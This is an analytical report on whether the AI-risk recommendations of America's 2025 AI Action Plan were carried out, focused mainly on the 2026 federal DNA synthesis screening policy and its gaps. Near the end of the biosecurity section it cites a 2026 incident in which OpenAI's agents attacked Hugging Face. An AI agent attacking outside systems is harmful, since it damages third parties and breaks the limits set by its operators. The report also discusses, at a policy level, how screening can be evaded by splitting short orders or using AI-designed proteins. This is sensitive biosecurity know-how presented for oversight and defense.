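# Were the risk provisions of America's 2025 AI Action Plan carried out? The record to December 2026

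## What did the plan recommend about AI risk, and what would count as carrying it out?

*America's AI Action Plan* is the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House released it on July 23, 2025, under the full title *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his capacity as national security adviser. Its three pillars are faster innovation, infrastructure (data centers, chip factories and the power to run them), and diplomacy and security abroad. The pillars contain thirty headings, each with a bulleted list of "recommended policy actions" that usually name a lead agency and a task.

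In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argue that the United States must win the AI race as it won the space race, because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. They raise risk near the end, in the last of three principles that apply to all the plan's pillars. The first two are that AI should benefit American workers and be free of ideological bias. The third is that the government must keep the technology from theft and misuse and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". None of the plan's bullets assigns this general monitoring to an agency. They address particular dangers, including deepfakes in court, chip smuggling and attacks on military data centers. Twenty-one of them, under six headings, concern biosecurity, the evaluation of AI models, research into how models work, and the response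 when AI systems fail or come under attack. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, picked out the same four areas in the group's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* and called them an opportunity to understand what goes on inside the black box.

The officials give a reason for each group of bullets, and the reasons mostly follow from the race. They want research on interpretability, which explains why a model produces a given output by studying its inner workings, because a system that nobody can predict is hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. They want tests of American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, partly because dangers in those models are likely to appear in foreign ones soon afterwards. On biology, they warn that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesize pathogens. They want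 incident response because AI systems will sometimes fail, and a failure should do as little damage as possible to critical services.

### Legal force

Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the three officials to write an action plan and submit it to the President within 180 days. Trump signed the order on January 23, 2025, and the officials met the deadline, give or take a day. The order did not require any agency to carry out the plan, and even its own instructions were subject to funding from Congress.

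A recommended policy action is therefore guidance from the President's staff to the agencies. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan "is not a formally binding document" and does not require agencies or companies to take specific actions. None of the 21 risk bullets has a deadline, an appropriation or a penalty. The closest thing to a deadline is a request for meetings "at least twice per year".

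The three executive orders that Trump signed on the same day work differently, because an executive order requires officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). For instance, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* states that the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, "shall issue guidance" within 120 days, which meant by November 20, 2025. OMB issued its memo on December 11 (Kraus, 2025, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*), three weeks after that binding deadline. The plan's bullets that have no date can't be checked for lateness in this way.

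None of the three orders took up the risk provisions. They covered the purchase of language models for government use, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI. They do touch on testing and security. Latham & Watkins note that a vendor can show its model's neutrality by disclosing evaluations, among other documents, and that an export package must include measures to secure its AI systems. Neither amounts to a program of national security testing. By contrast, Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked, had set agencies deadlines of between 30 and 365 days, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*.

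Observers disagreed about how much the plan's lack of legal force would matter. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the key proposals were only proposals and stayed within the federal government's existing tools. The American Action Forum, a think tank, went further, arguing in its paper *The AI Action Plan* that the plan's suggestions for protecting AI innovation would be unenforceable without action by Congress. That seems right for any rule that would bind private companies at large, but it is too strong for most of the risk bullets, which concern what agencies themselves do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish guidelines without a new statute, a research agency can open a program from its existing budget, and agencies that give grants can often attach conditions to them.

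Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, made much the same point in a post for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *America's AI Action Plan*. He introduced the plan as a catalogue of steps that agencies could take with existing funding and statutory authorities. The drawback is that a task without new money has to compete with the agency's existing work.

Two timelines, neither legally binding, can be used to measure progress. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports that White House officials expected agencies to implement the policies within six to twelve months, which puts the end of the window at July 2026. Ball wrote of steps for the coming one to three years, which would allow until July 2028. A recommendation with no visible results after July 2026 has missed the administration's own expectation.

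### The agencies and their bullets

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, led the drafting of the plan and oversees its execution, according to the House Science Committee's background paper for a January 2026 hearing with him, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). OSTP coordinates other agencies' work on AI but runs no laboratories or test centers of its own.

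Much of the technical work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST writes voluntary frameworks for organizations, including its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests AI models for the government and has voluntary agreements with AI companies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025.

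The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes the playbooks that civilian agencies follow when someone breaks into their networks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research. The Department of Energy (DOE), the Department of Defense (DOD), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) have supporting roles.

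The table lists all 21 bullets, condensed from the White House text. "Nucleic acid synthesis" means making DNA or RNA to order, and "attestation" is a supplier's own declaration that it screens what it sells.

| Heading in the plan | Recommended policy action | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in Biosecurity | Require every institution with federal research funding to use synthesis tools and providers that robustly screen sequences and verify customers; create enforcement mechanisms in place of voluntary attestation | None named |
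| | Convene government and industry to develop a mechanism through which synthesis providers share data and detect fraudulent or malicious customers | OSTP leads |
| | Build, maintain and update AI evaluations related to national security | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions |
| Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models (heading shortened) | Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers | CAISI leads, with agencies expert in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
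| | Evaluate adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence; assess capabilities, foreign adoption and the state of competition | CAISI leads, with national security agencies |
| | Prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, DOE, DOD, intelligence agencies |
| | Build, maintain and update AI evaluations related to national security (the biosecurity bullet again, word for word) | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions |
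| Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem | Publish guidelines and resources so that federal agencies can evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law | NIST, including CAISI |
| | Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | NIST, DOE, NSF and other science agencies lead |
| | Convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share best practices on building evaluations | CAISI |
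| | Invest in testbeds for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings | DOE, NSF |
| | Convene the NIST AI Consortium to establish new measurement science | Department of Commerce leads |
| Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs | Launch a technology development program on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness | DARPA leads, with CAISI and NSF |
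| | Prioritize the same fields in the forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan | None named here; another bullet makes OSTP the strategic plan's lead |
| | Coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws | DOD, DOE, CAISI, DHS, NSF, academic partners |
| Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response | Partner with industry so that the standards, frameworks and technical kits of incident response teams cover AI | NIST leads, including CAISI |
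| | Modify CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to cover AI systems and to require security chiefs to consult AI and privacy officials | No lead named; the playbooks are CISA's |
| | Encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information under Executive Order 14306 | DOD, DHS and ODNI lead |
| Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity | Establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for threat information across critical infrastructure sectors | DHS leads, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director |
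| | Issue and maintain guidance for companies on remediating and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS leads |
| | Ensure that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector, using existing channels | None named |

In the rows on research, "control" means keeping AI systems under human direction, and "adversarial robustness" means a system's ability to withstand inputs an attacker has designed to mislead it. A "backdoor" is hidden behavior that someone who knows the trigger can set off.

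The table contains twenty distinct recommendations, since one bullet appears twice. CAISI has a part in eleven of them, which makes the staffing and standing of this one small center unusually important to the whole set. OSTP is responsible for the plan but is named as the lead on only one recommendation. The most strongly worded recommendation, to require screening of synthetic DNA, is not assigned to anyone.

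It is fairly easy to check whether an agency has published guidelines, launched a program or modified a playbook, but much harder to say when it has finished "supporting" a science or "prioritizing" recruitment, since almost any grant or job advertisement would fit. Several bullets also contain more than one task, and the White House did not number them, which is partly why counts of the plan's recommendations vary so much. Latham & Watkins counted more than 90, Akin Gump counted over 100, and a list by Curl, which sorts the actions by agency, has between 125 and 150 depending on how one treats collaborations. A later outside audit used 103.

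### Telling whether a recommendation was carried out

Three labels are enough to describe the state of a recommendation. A bullet is "carried out" when a public output does what it recommends, "partly carried out" when the output does some of it, and "no public sign" when no known output corresponds to it. The middle label is necessary for cases like the DNA bullet, which contains both a requirement and a mechanism to enforce it, because an administration could deliver the requirement without the enforcement.

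Agencies could carry out some of the plan's recommendations without any public sign. Intelligence agencies can examine a Chinese model for backdoors without telling anyone, and Lutnick's June 2025 instructions to CAISI, as the House Science Committee summarizes them, mention only unclassified evaluations of capabilities and risks, so any classified work may remain secret. A long public silence is therefore strong evidence that recommended guidelines have not been published, but only weak evidence that an adversary's systems have not been evaluated.

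The kind of output an agency produces also matters. A funded program has a budget and people to do the work. Agency guidance is advice that its readers may ignore, while a binding order names someone who must comply. A speech or press release can announce any of these but doesn't put them into effect.

An output can satisfy the wording of a recommendation and still miss its purpose. An invented bullet might read, "Led by the Department of Transportation, publish guidance for ports on failures of AI-controlled cranes." If the department posted four pages advising every port to have a plan and telephone the manufacturer, it would have done what the bullet says. But a port manager whose cranes stopped would learn nothing from those pages about how to run them by hand or whom to alert. The fair verdict would be "carried out", with the gap stated next to it. For the real bullets, the purpose can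 be found in the reasons the three officials gave under each heading.

An action the plan recommended may have happened for other reasons, so we test attribution separately. We check whether the output cites the plan, whether it rests on some other authority, such as a statute or an earlier order, and whether it was a response to an event that came after the plan.

The second part affects several bullets, because they describe work that was already under way. In June 2025, a month before the plan, Lutnick had told CAISI to lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and help NIST write guidelines. Three of the plan's bullets recommend much the same work. NSF had requested public comments for the new National AI R&D Strategic Plan in April 2025. The bullet on sharing vulnerability information cites ongoing work under an executive order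 of June 6. The plan may have given these efforts more urgency or political cover.

An agency's citation of the plan also doesn't prove that the plan prompted its action. An agency loses nothing by mentioning the plan when it announces a program it had meant to launch anyway, and the mention may help the program survive the next budget. The House Science Committee describes one NSF funding call for automated laboratories as "in line with" a recommendation and an NSF partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia as "consistent with" the plan. Both phrases establish that the content matches, but NSF might have done the same without the plan. Better evidence often comes from dates, such as when the money was requested, when drafting began, and what happened in the weeks before the announcement.

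## Did the biosecurity recommendation become a binding rule on ordering synthetic DNA?

The plan's first biosecurity bullet became a binding rule, but only for people and institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must check orders with software that NIST has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It was issued fifteen months after a deadline that Trump had set before the plan came out.

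### How a supplier screens an order

A biologist who needs a gene can order it online by sending a company the sequence as text. The company makes the molecule and ships it. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), explains that she can also make it in her own laboratory on a benchtop synthesizer.

The same service could supply the material to build a virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic nucleic acids, without starting from a live virus. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount both episodes and the calls for tighter control that followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic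 acid screening policies*.

Screening begins with software that compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The health department described one method in its 2010 guidance to suppliers. The program reads both strands of the DNA and translates them into protein, since different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. It then looks for the closest match in a reference database such as GenBank, the government's public collection of sequences. If the closest match is a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, the program flags the order, unless an unregulated sequence matches equally well.

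The supplier also has to know who is buying, so it checks every customer's identity. Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when a sequence is flagged, suppliers look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. Since 2010, federal guidance has advised suppliers to contact the FBI if they can't resolve their doubts.

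If the software compares 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at a time, it catches small fragments, but strings that short also turn up in harmless organisms, and an expert has to clear each false alarm. Commenters told the health department in 2020 that the cost of this review was growing as a share of the falling price of DNA. Comparing 200 nucleotides at a time creates less review work but lets through smaller pieces that a buyer could later join together.

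Tests of the system have had mixed results. Epstein and his colleagues at RAND describe one from 2024, in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group for screening, objected that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened correctly. That is a fair defense of the customer checks, since the buyers were scientists, but it is less reassuring about a buyer with a convincing false affiliation. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organizations showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The team's software patch caught all but 3 percent of the malicious orders.

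### The 2024 framework

Until 2025 no federal rule required researchers to buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that screened orders. A federal advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so such a condition would reach most of them.

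The Biden administration was the first to use federal grant conditions to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Its October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and required funding agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. OSTP released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, 2024, and a final version in September.

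OSTP planned two stages, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out. From April 26, 2025, suppliers had to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against the government's control lists and verify the legitimacy of customers whose orders they flagged. From October 13, 2026, they would have to do three harder things:

- screen stretches as short as 50 nucleotides;
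- look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even when these came from organisms on no control list;
- detect sets of short orders that a buyer could assemble into something dangerous.

Suppliers showed their compliance by attesting to it, either on their website or in a statement provided on request. CDC, the public health agency, prepared a form for this, but suppliers could make the declaration another way. Twist Bioscience's *Regulatory and Quality Information*, for instance, states that the company adheres to all of the framework's requirements.

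The government had no method for testing such statements, which are the "voluntary attestation" that the plan proposed to replace. Biden's order had assigned NIST to develop technical specifications and ways of assessing compliance, and Homeland Security to stress-test the screening systems. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had done so when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Gammack calls the industry's own version of voluntary attestation "largely an honor system" and argues that a supplier that skips screening can win business from one that pays for it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the incentive he describes is real.

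### Executive Order 14292 and the missed deadline

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Much of it concerns gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, every federal life-sciences grant or contract must make compliance material to payment. Violators may lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-sciences grants for up to five years, and the government may treat a violation as the institution's own.

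When the plan came out, the President had already instructed OSTP to produce very nearly what the plan's screening bullet recommended, and OSTP's deadline was eleven days away.

August 3 passed without a new framework. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) still listed it as pending in March 2026. Epstein and his colleagues had seen no replacement when they published in June, and speculated that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) might set the requirement itself as part of a review of its biosafety policies. That month the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what further authority it would need from Congress. The senator's questions suggest that the administration had disclosed little about its progress.

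By then, leading AI developers were also asking for regulation. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a June open letter in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many biosecurity figures called for mandatory screening. The White House issued its policy about five months later.

### Whether the old framework applied in the meantime

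The new policy came eighteen months after Trump's order, and observers disagree about whether grantees had to follow the 2024 framework in the meantime. Epstein and his colleagues write that the order rescinded the framework, and ChinaTalk also reports that the administration dropped it. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says the framework remained in place until OSTP revised it. Mehta and Hopkins trace the doubt to January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order under which the framework had been created.

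The health department's notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, states that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework to comply with Trump's order, and promises an update once the new one is available. ASPR didn't say whether grantees had to keep following the requirement in the meantime. NIH was much clearer about the part of the order on gain-of-function research. Its *Implementation Update* stated that dangerous research of this kind must pause until a new policy was in place.

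The argument for continuity seems stronger, given the wording. An instruction to revise or replace a document within 90 days does not repeal it, and a grant condition normally lasts until the agency changes the grant's terms. At least some people in the field treated the framework as still in force. Twist Bioscience still had its attestation online in July 2026. Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360 on October 2, treated the framework's second stage as due to start on October 13.

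Epstein and his colleagues heard from researchers who were confused about which rules applied. The framework had replaced the health department's voluntary 2023 guidance, so if Trump's order had rescinded the framework, that guidance might be back in effect. Some researchers thought the guidance no longer applied either.

The second stage fared worst. Under it, suppliers were supposed to start identifying sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a control list. Ram reported that guidance on how to apply this standard, promised before the deadline, had not appeared. The White House replaced the framework 23 days after the stage was due to begin.

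Most likely, the framework remained a formal condition for grantees whose awards included it, but no agency had a working way to check compliance. The October 2026 stage probably took effect formally but not in practice.

### What the 2026 policy requires

A week after the policy was released, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan described its terms in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Their organization, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every buyer.

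The main requirement applies to customers. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, including through another institution's grant, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a NIST-verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

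| | 2024 framework | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 on October 13, 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of screening software | Left to the supplier | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with testing by NIST |
| Reports to the authorities | Suppliers report potentially illegitimate purchases | Screeners report flagged orders directly; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
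| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers check the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

Several of these terms come from earlier guidance. The health department had recommended the 50-nucleotide window in 2023, and OSTP had already scheduled it for October 2026. The eight-year period comes from the 2010 guidance, which based it on the time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose. Members of the industry consortium already kept their screening records that long.

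The larger change is that NIST will judge whether screening is good enough. It will write the standards for screening and customer verification, and maintain the list and algorithm that determine what counts as a sequence of concern. Suppliers had asked for something like this for years. When commenters requested a government database of dangerous sequences in 2010, the health department declined, partly because it thought one that went beyond the existing control lists was not technically feasible. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, probing them for weaknesses as an adversary would. This should expose poor screening software, which a supplier could previously use while attesting in good faith that it complied.

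Benchtop synthesizers had been hard to regulate. A manufacturer can check who buys a machine, but the owner can then make DNA without ordering it from anyone. When the health department proposed covering these machines in 2022, commenters asked how screening would work after the sale. The new policy requires the machine to refuse a job until a verified screener approves it. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, and it does not cover machines already in laboratories.

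The penalties follow the May 2025 order. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also points to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university that certifies compliance, buys from an uncertified supplier and then claims grant money could be making a false claim. That gives university administrators a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

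None of this could start immediately, because suppliers can't comply until NIST writes standards and verifies screeners. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal Science, gives a phase-in of 340 days, which would end on October 11, 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Science that the move from voluntary screening to verification was real progress, but he worried about how much NIST must do in so short a time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but questioned the 50-nucleotide threshold, since an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them.

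### One order under each set of rules

Suppose a university lab with an NIH grant is developing a diagnostic test and needs a 150-nucleotide piece of a regulated virus as a reference sample. It orders the piece on May 1, 2025, after the framework's first stage began but before Trump ordered a replacement.

The laboratory must first find a supplier that has attested to following the framework. Rutgers, for example, told its researchers to ask their funding agencies which suppliers had attested, and strongly recommended members of the industry consortium. The supplier then confirms who the customer is. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it can check the sequence with commercial, open-source or in-house software. But the DNA in this order is shorter than the 200-nucleotide window, so the framework doesn't require the supplier to screen it before shipping it.

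If the laboratory had instead ordered a 600-nucleotide piece of the same virus, the software would have found the regulated virus as the closest match. The supplier would then have needed evidence that the laboratory had a legitimate use for it, a check that ASPR recommends for any order containing a sequence of concern. If the evidence was satisfactory, the supplier would have shipped the order and kept a record for at least three years. If the supplier had attested falsely and screened nothing, the laboratory would still have received its DNA, and the government would probably not have found out.

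The university might also have a core facility that makes DNA for its own researchers. If that facility synthesized and distributed DNA as a transactional service, it counted as a supplier under the framework and had a supplier's duties, including attestation (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

Suppose the laboratory places the same 150-nucleotide order in November 2027, with the new policy fully in force. It must use a certified supplier, which must screen a piece of that length. If the sequence is on NIST's list, the screener flags the order and reports it to a federal authority such as the FBI. The supplier verifies the laboratory, whose university affiliation and diagnostic project should make this fairly easy, then ships the DNA and keeps the record for at least eight years. Under the new policy, then, an innocent order can be reported to the authorities, whereas the old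 framework only required suppliers to report purchases that looked illegitimate.

If the laboratory used a cheaper, uncertified supplier instead, it would put its own grant at risk and possibly the university's other life-sciences funding. It would break the rule even if the DNA were harmless, because the policy governs where grantees buy as well as what they buy. If the laboratory used a newly purchased benchtop machine, the machine could not make the piece until a verified screener gave approval.

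### The plan's part in the policy

The policy contains the requirement and the enforcement recommended in the plan's bullet, so the bullet counts as carried out. However, the policy applies only to recipients of life-sciences funding, not to every institution with federal funding for scientific research as the plan proposed, and the new duties don't fully apply until October 2027.

The White House issued the policy under Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed 79 days before the plan came out, so the plan should not be credited with this result. The loss of funding, the five-year limit on ineligibility and the responsibility of institutions for their researchers come from that order. The purchasing requirement comes from the Biden framework, and the idea of tying grants to screening is nearly twenty years old. Even without the plan, OSTP would have had a presidential instruction to write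 these rules. The same order led to a separate policy on dangerous experiments, which NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

There is little evidence that the plan affected the policy's timing. OSTP missed the order's deadline less than two weeks after the plan's release, and then missed the twelve-month window that officials had given for the plan. Epstein and his colleagues did, however, take the plan as a sign that screening remained a priority for the administration, which may have helped keep the work going. ChinaTalk's account suggests that events in 2026 had more influence. According to ChinaTalk, the administration had largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity until that year's AI security incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, made officials take such risks more seriously. The order of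 events fits that explanation but doesn't prove that the incidents prompted the White House to finish the policy.

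## What does the new DNA screening policy leave undone?

The 2026 screening policy doesn't cover people who buy synthetic DNA without federal life-sciences funding. It also doesn't create a way for DNA suppliers to share data about fraudulent or malicious customers, which was the plan's second biosecurity item. The third item, testing AI models, is CAISI's job. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers, but neither is known to have left committee.

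### Buyers outside the policy

The policy applies only to life-sciences grantees, so it leaves out some institutions that the plan would have covered. There are probably few of them, since most people who order DNA are doing biology. But an institute that stores computer data in DNA and has only engineering grants would come under the plan's wording and might escape the policy. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had asked OSTP to apply the rule to whole institutions and to all federal research funding connected with nucleic acid synthesis, because this would speed the market's move toward screening. The administration could still close the gap without Congress, since agencies can attach the same condition to their other research grants.

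The gap is much wider for private money, because companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The plan left them out too, so this gap is consistent with the plan, but it may fall short of Trump's May 2025 order on biological research. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, points out that the order also required a strategy for comprehensive screening where no federal money is involved, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reads it the same way. There is no public sign of a separate strategy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the November policy's text has only a line about implementing it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", with no detail or enforcement.

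If one estimate is right that about three-quarters of American customers have federal funding, the policy misses at least one in four. The problem is probably worse than that figure suggests, because someone planning harm is more likely to be a buyer with no grant to lose. Dangerous work doesn't necessarily need a large budget, either. Canadian researchers revealed in 2017 that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for $100,000, according to a WIRED story transcribed on Podchaser.

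A supplier that serves private customers as well as those the policy covers may well screen everybody, since running two systems would be awkward, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing obliges it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening at all. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will encourage companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous material (王).

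The policy also has limited reach over foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent and warns that an America-only system would leave customers free to order from more permissive countries. The policy does have some effect abroad, because a foreign company that wants to sell to American grantees would presumably have to become certified. Mehta and Hopkins expect American market-access requirements to spread screening through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. The incentive would be stronger if the requirement covered sales to all American customers, not just grantees.

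### Sharing data about suspicious customers

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audited the whole plan up to August 27, 2026, found no OSTP-led mechanism for sharing data on suspect customers. The auditors cautioned that some work may not be public. That is less likely here than it would be for intelligence work, because a system used by dozens of private companies would be hard to keep secret, but a small pilot could exist unannounced.

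The November policy doesn't appear to fill the gap. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it, the policy requires reports only to the government, under timelines and procedures that NIST will standardize.

A report to the FBI is useful, but it doesn't by itself warn other suppliers. If a supplier discovers that a customer has invented his university post, it may turn him away and report him, and the FBI may open an investigation. But if he then approaches a second supplier, that company has to decide within days whether to fill the order, without knowing about the first refusal. A shared system would have warned it. The FBI could pass the warning on, but the policy is not known to require this, and investigators often have reasons to keep an inquiry confidential.

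By pooling data, suppliers could also spot patterns that none of them can see alone. Franz lists information-sharing among the remedies for suspicious purchases that a customer splits among companies. The plan's mechanism was supposed to help suppliers notice such purchases beforehand, whereas the policy's eight-year record-keeping rule helps investigators reconstruct them afterwards.

Suppliers have had good reasons not to build this themselves. They compete for the same customers, and a list of who is ordering which genes is commercially sensitive. If one company wrongly flagged a scientist, every other company might refuse her orders too. Under the plan, the government was to bring the companies together, presumably because somebody would have to settle what suppliers may share, who can see it and how a customer can correct a mistake.

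Other efforts come close but don't do this. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say their nonprofit, Sentinel Bio, wants to develop ways to relay signs of misuse to law enforcement, so again the information would go to the authorities. In September 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill that would have Homeland Security identify the biotechnology industry's information-sharing organizations, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bill aims to protect the industry from attack and doesn't deal with suspicious buyers of DNA.

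The data-sharing recommendation is therefore labelled "no public sign". This is odd, because the plan named a lead agency for it but assigned mandatory screening to nobody, and mandatory screening still produced a binding rule. This is probably because the screening rule was backed by a presidential order as well as the plan, and the data-sharing mechanism was backed only by the plan.

### The experts' objections

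The policy drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to a summary line from the magazine Science that Homeland Security News Wire reproduces. Most of its critics wanted the policy and think it should go further.

Monrad and colleagues, who call the policy "a big step", share Esvelt's general worry about short sequences. They write that new methods of assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. The policy's defenders can reply that 50 nucleotides is a quarter of the previous window, and that a lower limit would produce more false alarms for experts to clear. NIST may also be able to improve detection without a new policy, by updating its definition of a sequence of concern. The policy is due for review at least every four years,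 which looks slow compared with the changes that Monrad and colleagues say they have tracked over six months.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own, which the policy exempts. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require them to (王). The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes a time when the United States had few requirements for such machines, and many of the exempt ones date from then.

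The policy also falls short of the plan here. The plan would have required federally funded institutions to use synthesis "tools", as well as providers, that screen, and a machine already in a university laboratory is such a tool. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out, though nobody has given a date for that. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

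Gronvall also objects that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA, when there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her objection is a fair warning against treating the policy as a complete biosecurity program, and the policy's supporters mostly agree. Sentinel Bio is starting a program on other points of control, including contract research organizations, automated laboratories and live pathogens. Esvelt, who defends the policy, claims only that it will make DNA harder to misuse.

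The most serious objection may be about money. Drew Endy, who worried about NIST's workload, also said it was uncertain whether the agency would get the funds (王). The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. Without verified screeners, no supplier can be certified, and grantees would have nobody they were allowed to buy from. If NIST falls behind, the government will probably have to postpone the October 2027 date or accept weaker proof of compliance in the meantime. Universities will also need staff, since Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for their biosafety officers.

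### The bills in Congress

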